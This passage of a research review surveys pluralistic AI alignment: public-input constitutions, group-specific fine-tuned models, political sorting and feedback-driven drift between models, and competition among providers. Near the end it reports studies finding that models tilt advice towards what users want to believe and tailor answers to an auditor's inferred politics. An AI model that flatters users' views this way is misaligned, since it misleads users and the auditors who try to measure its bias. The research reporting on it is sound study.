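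The best-liked model in the US sample won only 45 percent of the time when it appeared alongside three others, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone's preferences in a given population. That seems right, but a person who preferred another model may still have been quite happy with the winner. Also, none of the 21 models had been built for a particular outlook, so we can't tell from the study how many people would have picked one that was.

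### Agreeing on principles, disagreeing on answers

Both projects can be right. Huang and colleagues asked people in one country about general principles and kept the ones that both opinion groups liked. Kirk and colleagues sought out contested topics and asked people in many countries to judge actual answers. Two people can agree that a chatbot should be balanced on abortion, yet each think the same reply is slanted towards the other side.

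PRISM's participants show both patterns. When asked to write instructions for an AI in their own words, they often asked for factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness, much of which would have fitted into the American constitution. Yet the qualities they called important in the survey only weakly matched the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer. The design of the task may explain part of that mismatch, but if the rest is real, votes on abstract statements do not reliably predict which behaviour people will like.

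Huang and colleagues acknowledge much the same problem. They never asked how to weigh one principle against another and left conflicts to the model, and they say that such trade-offs will need "much more human input and care". When a terminally ill user asks about an assisted death, for example, the principle that favours respect for human autonomy conflicts with the principle against encouraging users to harm themselves. Supporters and opponents of assisted dying could vote for both principles but disagree about which should take priority, and the model decides that for all of them.

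The experiment had other limits. Participants voted on the statements without discussing them with one another or seeing examples of how a model might apply them. The researchers gave every principle equal weight, though some surely matter more to people than others, and they had no direct test of whether the model followed its constitution.

The researchers were also clear that 1,002 Americans could not speak for anyone else. Their method requires its users to define the relevant public, so that nobody mistakes one population's rules for universal ones. Each public could therefore have its own constitution, and so its own model, which means the strongest case for shared rules is compatible with having many models. But the method has no rule for how finely to divide people. If the researchers had treated their two opinion groups as two publics, each could have had its own principle on liberty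 and the common good.

### Separate models for separate raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built models from the ratings of different groups and measured how much the models differed. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Raters differed at least slightly on about 85 percent of the answers. Men judged the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, and conservatives found them about 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did.

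The researchers then fine-tuned separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, and repeated this with seven base models. The resulting models differed modestly. Those trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was about 5 points higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and nearly 5 points higher in models trained on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. In each pair, the model that scored better was trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original answers more harshly. The gaps may therefore reflect how strict the raters were as much as what they valued.

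How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. They trained models on the same toxicity ratings in five ways:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of only the majority's improved the score by 0.084, more than twice the gap between the women's and men's models. Requiring full consensus did worst, perhaps partly because it discarded most of the data. But the amount of data cannot fully explain the results, since averaging left a single rating per answer, as majority voting did, and performed far better. An average still reflects the views of a dissenting minority, which a majority vote removes.

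Agreement within each demographic group was low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This weakens the case for one model per group. A model for conservatives or for women would average away a great deal of disagreement among its users, as RLHF does for the whole population. A single model trained on everyone's ratings, with the disagreement left in, may gain more than a set of group models would. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, scored all the results, so the study relied on one model's judgments of toxicity even though it was about how people disagree on it. Ali and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's scores agreed with human experts' 85 percent of the time.

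### Models for particular communities

When CIP announced the experiment with Anthropic, it already hoped that communities would use such techniques to train "culturally- and context-specific models", and that the same processes would be used for general models. Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (December 2023) also described the method as one that developers could extend to broader groups or tailor to specific communities.

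By late 2024, CIP was calling in its newsletter for "a healthy, pluralistic ecosystem of models that serve different needs at different scales". Few people in this field have endorsed having many models so directly. CIP's annual review, *2024*, placed community input midway between personalisation (a model for each person) and "regression to the mean" (one bland model for all).

CIP then tried the idea out. *Community Models*, which it published in November 2025, describes a tool that lets any group write a constitution through Polis and group-aware consensus. The tool has an existing model check each question against the constitution, draft a reply, criticise the draft and revise it. Because the model is not retrained, the results are closer to steerable pluralism than to separately trained models.

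Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that worked in Sinhala, Tamil and English and could explain technology policy with local examples. Nigerian influencers wanted one that respected the country's religious and cultural norms and suggested local solutions before outside ones. The third group, people returning to society after long prison sentences, wrote a rule that the model should always put legal counsel before contact with a parole officer. They had good reason, because therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear. CIP doubts that a panel of outside experts would have thought of this rule. But a rule like that comes from knowledge of a situation, and people of any political outlook could accept it once they understood the reason for it.

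All three groups finished their constitutions and got working models, then mostly did not use them. CIP says this is because people use chatbots alone and can usually get what they want by asking ChatGPT for it. Participants also found it easier to agree that a model should be fair or respectful than to say what existing models got wrong. CIP now thinks collective rules are most useful where individuals can't change the settings, as when a school district adopts an AI tutor or a hospital uses AI to decide which patients to see first. The groups' experience suggests that willingness to help write a model's values is a poor predictor of wanting to use the model. But these were prototypes without much of a plan for reaching users, so they don't prove that nobody wants a community model.

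CIP has since put more of its effort into testing general models. Its 2025 review, *Democracy and AI*, describes turning public input into evaluations for AI companies and governments to adopt. In January 2026, CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* announced benchmarks made with Anthropic. In October 2026, CIP reported on an evaluation of how models handle free expression, which it built with 2,200 people from the United States, Britain and India. These evaluations give different publics a say in judging a model they all share.

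Anthropic has stayed with one main set of values. The online edition of *Claude's Constitution* covers all its mainline, general-access models, with an exception for some models built for specialised uses. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, credit Anthropic colleagues, outside reviewers and several Claude models with contributing to the current document. The company has also consulted far more users than it did in 2023. Nearly 81,000 users described what they want from AI in a study reported on Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, and they came from 159 countries, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). However, describing their hopes to a company gives people less influence than voting on its rules.

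## Whether separate models would divide their users

Kirk and colleagues listed polarisation among the risks of personalised models, and value-specific models carry the same risk. If liberals and conservatives come to rely on models that give them different answers, they may lose a shared basis for argument, which is known as fragmentation. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall liked that with separate models, no company would seem to dictate values to everyone, but he wondered whether people should choose an AI that tells them only what they already believe.

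Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, split the worry into three steps: people choose models for political reasons, the models learn from their own users and drift apart, and the drift affects which model people choose next. If all three happen, the process reinforces itself. The evidence is fairly good for the first step, comes only from the laboratory for the second, and is almost absent for the third.

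### Choosing a model by its politics

Heseltine, Bail and colleagues tested whether Americans choose AI systems along party lines, in an experiment with 1,884 people that Törnberg and colleagues summarise. Participants judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one of the systems, knowing that accurate answers would earn them money. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the later, paid one, so paying for accuracy did not remove it. Overall, 71 percent of participants returned to a model they had preferred before. The paper's figures imply that this rate was about 77 percent among participants who saw brand names and 65 percent among those who saw neutral labels, so brands explain only part of the loyalty.

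With two models and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a 20-point gap would split each model's audience roughly 60 to 40, which is still far from segregation.

Sorting was stronger when people could easily see the slant. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect a left-leaning outlook, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. After seeing a list of each bot's typical sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC or Fox News and Breitbart, 293 Americans chose between them. The left-leaning bot attracted 88.8 percent of liberals and 75.4 percent of moderates. Among conservatives, 64.2 percent chose the right-leaning bot and the rest chose the left-leaning one.

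People also sort themselves by party outside experiments. *@Grok Is This True?* examined 1.67 million fact-checking requests X users sent to Grok and Perplexity in 2025. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

Sorting does less harm if the models agree on the facts, and the two fact-checking bots mostly did. The left bot correctly judged 90 to 91 percent of false headlines and 88 to 91 percent of true ones, compared with 85 to 91 percent and 80 to 86 percent for the right bot. In a companion study, 412 people used both bots in turn and generally believed whichever one they were using. Trust in a headline rose by 0.93 on a five-point scale when a bot correctly confirmed it as true, and fell by 0.78 when a bot correctly rejected it as false. The bot's politics mattered only for true headlines that were far from the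 reader's own politics. People were slower to accept these from a bot they also saw as politically distant.

These results are encouraging, but He and colleagues had told both bots to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. A company selling a partisan model would not have to do that. People also followed the bots when the bots were wrong. Trust in a true headline fell by about one point when a bot called it false. Among people who had chosen their own bot, conservatives and liberals began with about the same trust in true headlines from reputable outlets, but conservatives ended up trusting them slightly less than liberals did.

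Models can also change people's opinions. Researchers at the University of Washington asked Democrats and Republicans to make political decisions with help from ordinary ChatGPT or from a version with a liberal or conservative bias. Members of both parties leaned towards the bias of the chatbot they used. If everyone chose a model that shared their politics, this would push the parties apart. General-purpose models may have the opposite effect. According to a newspaper column excerpted in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Grok nudges people towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudge them towards the centre-left, but all four move hardliners away from the extremes.

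### Learning from a one-sided audience

To test the second link, Törnberg and colleagues made pairs of identical copies of three open models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. One copy in each pair then learned from simulated users who were 90 percent Democrats, and the other from simulated users who were 90 percent Republicans.

The training questions were 500 items from OpinionQA on which the parties differ most. The base model wrote eight answers to each question. Each simulated user then marked an answer their party supports most as best and one it supports least as worst. After training on these pairs, the copies answered 160 new questions that also divide the parties. Averaged over five runs, the two Qwen copies chose different answers on 40.9 percent of these questions, the Mistral copies on 12.1 percent and the GPT-OSS copies on 20.6 percent.

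Two copies can differ without differing politically, so the researchers gave each answer a political margin:

m(a) = s_D(a) − s_R(a)

Here s_D and s_R are the shares of Democrats and Republicans who choose answer a. An answer that 70 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans choose has a margin of 0.30. In every run, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave answers with a higher average margin than its twin, but the difference was small. The values that Törnberg and colleagues carried over into their simulation imply an average of only about 0.02 to 0.05, so many of the disagreements must have been mild or have cancelled out.

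The drift could also spread to subjects left out of training. When the researchers removed an area, such as economic policy, from the training questions, the Qwen copies still disagreed on 39.8 percent of questions in that area, or 33.7 percent with a different prompt. Mistral showed a stable partisan shift mainly on economic policy and welfare, and the direction of GPT-OSS's changes varied.

In a test on a smaller Qwen model, mixing the two audiences' feedback nearly stopped the drift. The copies disagreed on 31.9 percent of questions when each learned only from its own audience, 16.9 percent when half the feedback came from the whole population, and 3.8 percent when all of it did. The main experiment did not measure how far two copies diverge by chance, because it had no pair of copies with the same mix of users. The 3.8 percent figure suggests that chance explains little of the disagreement,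 at least in the small model, though the researchers ran each condition only once.

Törnberg and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the effect. They call the 90/10 contrast a stress test, and it is much sharper than the 60/40 split that the choice experiment suggests. Their simulated users were also more united than real ones. Every simulated Democrat favoured the answer most popular among Democrats, whereas Ali and colleagues found low agreement within demographic groups. With gentler training, the Qwen copies gave different answers to only 3.1 percent of questions and the Mistral copies to 3.8 percent. Real users rarely give feedback on survey questions, and companies disclose little about how they use the feedback they get.

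Outside the laboratory, design has probably divided models more than drift has. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reported tests of seven chatbots from around the time of Claude Sonnet 4. All but Grok had changed little in response to the new politics in Washington, but new chatbots on conservative social media sites were starting to divide the market. Developers built these new chatbots, like RightWingGPT, to lean one way from the start, so drift does not explain their slant and pooling feedback would defeat their purpose.

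### When small differences grow

Törnberg and colleagues then used a simulation to see what would happen if choice and learning fed each other. It has 5,000 users and four models, each with a position from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Half the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4, while the models all start near zero. At each of 100 steps, users tend to choose a model close to their own position, and then each model moves:

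new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

In this formula, z is the model's position and f is the average feedback from its current users. The learning rate η sets how quickly the model adjusts to that feedback, and λ pulls it back towards the centre. A further number, α, sets how much users care about political fit.

A model that starts slightly to the right attracts a slightly right-leaning audience. If that audience is far enough to the right of the model, its feedback outweighs the pull to the centre and the model moves further right, which attracts a still more right-leaning audience. If not, the model drifts back. Törnberg and colleagues located the tipping point by running the simulation with many combinations of values. For small differences between models, the equations give an approximate condition for growth:

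0.41 × α > 1 + λ/η

where 0.41 is the average user's distance from the centre. With the paper's standard values, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, α has to be above about 2.9.

The choice experiment does not show whether real users are that sensitive, because it did not measure how different the models seemed to them. If a perceived distance of 0.05 produced the 19.9-point gap, α is about 4 and the models move apart, but if the distance was 0.10, α is about 2 and the differences shrink. With the smaller gap from the first task, the same distances give α values of about 2 and 1. Most of these estimates fall below the tipping point, although the main simulation used an α of 4. Users' habit of returning to the same model can push a borderline market past the tipping point.

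When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models, the drift largely disappeared, even though users still chose models based on politics. One company could easily pool feedback across its own models. Rival companies with different audiences would need something like shared datasets or common audits. Törnberg and colleagues point out that someone would then have to decide whose preferences the shared target reflects. The same difficulty arose with the public constitutions.

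The simulation assumes the third link, which nobody has tested directly. Törnberg and colleagues suggest testing it by offering people a blind choice between the two trained copies. Users may not notice such differences in ordinary use. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, described a test in which the research team Convovo demanded that models recommend a candidate in each of 479 American elections. When the models named a major-party candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat about 97 percent of the time and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican about 92 percent of the time. But Convovo had used the developer interfaces. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, so most users would never have seen the difference.

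### The case for competition

Having several providers may also be good for users, even if no provider shares the users' aims. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this with game theory in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. In their model, each provider designs an AI to steer people towards actions the provider likes, and users then pick the AI that helps them most.

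Suppose two providers offer AI advisers to a car buyer who cares equally about safety and price. One provider works for an insurer and wants her to buy a safe car, and the other works for a discount dealer and wants her to buy a cheap one. If both give her poor advice, either could offer her an adviser that served her perfectly, and she would switch to it. She would then get a better combination of safety and price, so at least one provider would also get more of what it wanted. That provider has a reason to make the offer, so the poor advice cannot last.

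The argument assumes that the buyer's aims are a positively weighted mix of what the providers want from her, which Collina and colleagues call Weak Market Alignment. It also assumes that a provider can improve its offer to her without changing what it tells anyone else.

The following example illustrates their proof that untailored models can fail. Two parties each run a chatbot, and Ana and Ben both need to know where to vote. The first party wants Ana to vote but cares more about keeping Ben at home, and the second party wants the reverse. If each chatbot has to give everyone the same answer, telling Ana means telling Ben, so both parties prefer to tell nobody. If the chatbots can tailor their answers, the first party tells Ana, the second tells Ben, and both can vote.

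A value-specific model that anyone can download is an untailored model in this sense, so the result favours competing personalised assistants over a set of fixed models. Fixed models can still serve everyone under a stricter condition: each provider's aims are a positive mix of users' aims, every user matters to at least one provider, and the providers can share everything they know. A model that a community builds for itself might come close to meeting this condition, but a partisan product built to win votes or sell advertising probably would not.

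Collina and colleagues checked their conditions on OpinionQA, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. A positively weighted mix of the models' answers matched the groups' answers well, and adding models improved the match. Errors were about 40 percent larger under the stricter condition. This shows that the models' opinions were varied enough for the theorem, but the models were not competing for users.

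The theorem also assumes that users know which model is best for them and use it perfectly. The fact-checking study casts doubt on this, since most conservatives chose the slightly less accurate bot and people believed both bots' mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* analyses an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off its user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who understand this can correct for the tilt, though they still learn less. Those who underestimate it mistake the AI's accommodation of their political views for information.

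The paper's model leaves out effects on shared public debate. It assumes that each user's welfare depends only on their own action and the facts, and that each provider's aims are a sum over individual users. A market could therefore pass every test in the paper even if its users lost the ability to argue with one another.

### More models without more variety

Having more models also does less for pluralism if they all give much the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers by converting them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71 to 82 percent. Answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and the American model GPT-4o were 81 percent similar, and both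 models began a description of an iPhone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

But two descriptions of the same phone case are bound to be somewhat alike. Jiang and colleagues gave 10 to 20 percent as the usual similarity between random answers, but those were answers to different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Some of that similarity remained under their stricter comparison, and changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

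Even the weaker finding suggests that rival general-purpose models may differ too little to prevent the monoculture that the Roadmap warned about. The study provides less evidence about models built for particular outlooks. Its measure could also miss political disagreement, since two replies that recommended opposing candidates in nearly the same words would probably count as similar. Models could therefore divide people over politics while being alike in most other ways.

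### One model that answers each side differently

A single model might keep both Democrats and Republicans as users by adapting to each. Törnberg and colleagues explored this by training one copy of each model on an even mix of Democratic and Republican feedback, labeled with each user's party. They then asked each copy the same questions as a Democrat and as a Republican. Mistral changed its answer on 19 to 24 percent of questions, Qwen changed on only 3 to 4 percent, and GPT-OSS was inconsistent. In the main experiment, the Mistral copies had drifted apart least and the Qwen copies most. Perhaps a model that can adapt to individual users changes less overall during training, but three models with one training run each are too few to tell.

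Deployed assistants adapt in similar ways, as Timoneda's audit found on abortion. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that, in every model it tested, a user's stated ideology affected political answers more than any other biographical detail. The effect looks much smaller with real users. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans put election questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts just before the November midterms, with its memory of them switched on and then off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The shift came from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on. These results are preliminary.

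So far there is better evidence that personalisation hides division than that it replaces it. No study has shown that people sort themselves less because their assistant adapts to them, and Törnberg and colleagues warn that people could choose a congenial model and then have its answers tailored to them further. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because a model may adapt to them as well. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) argues that the standard political questionnaires, which usually place models on the left, partly measure how a model responds to the kind of person it infers the auditor to be.
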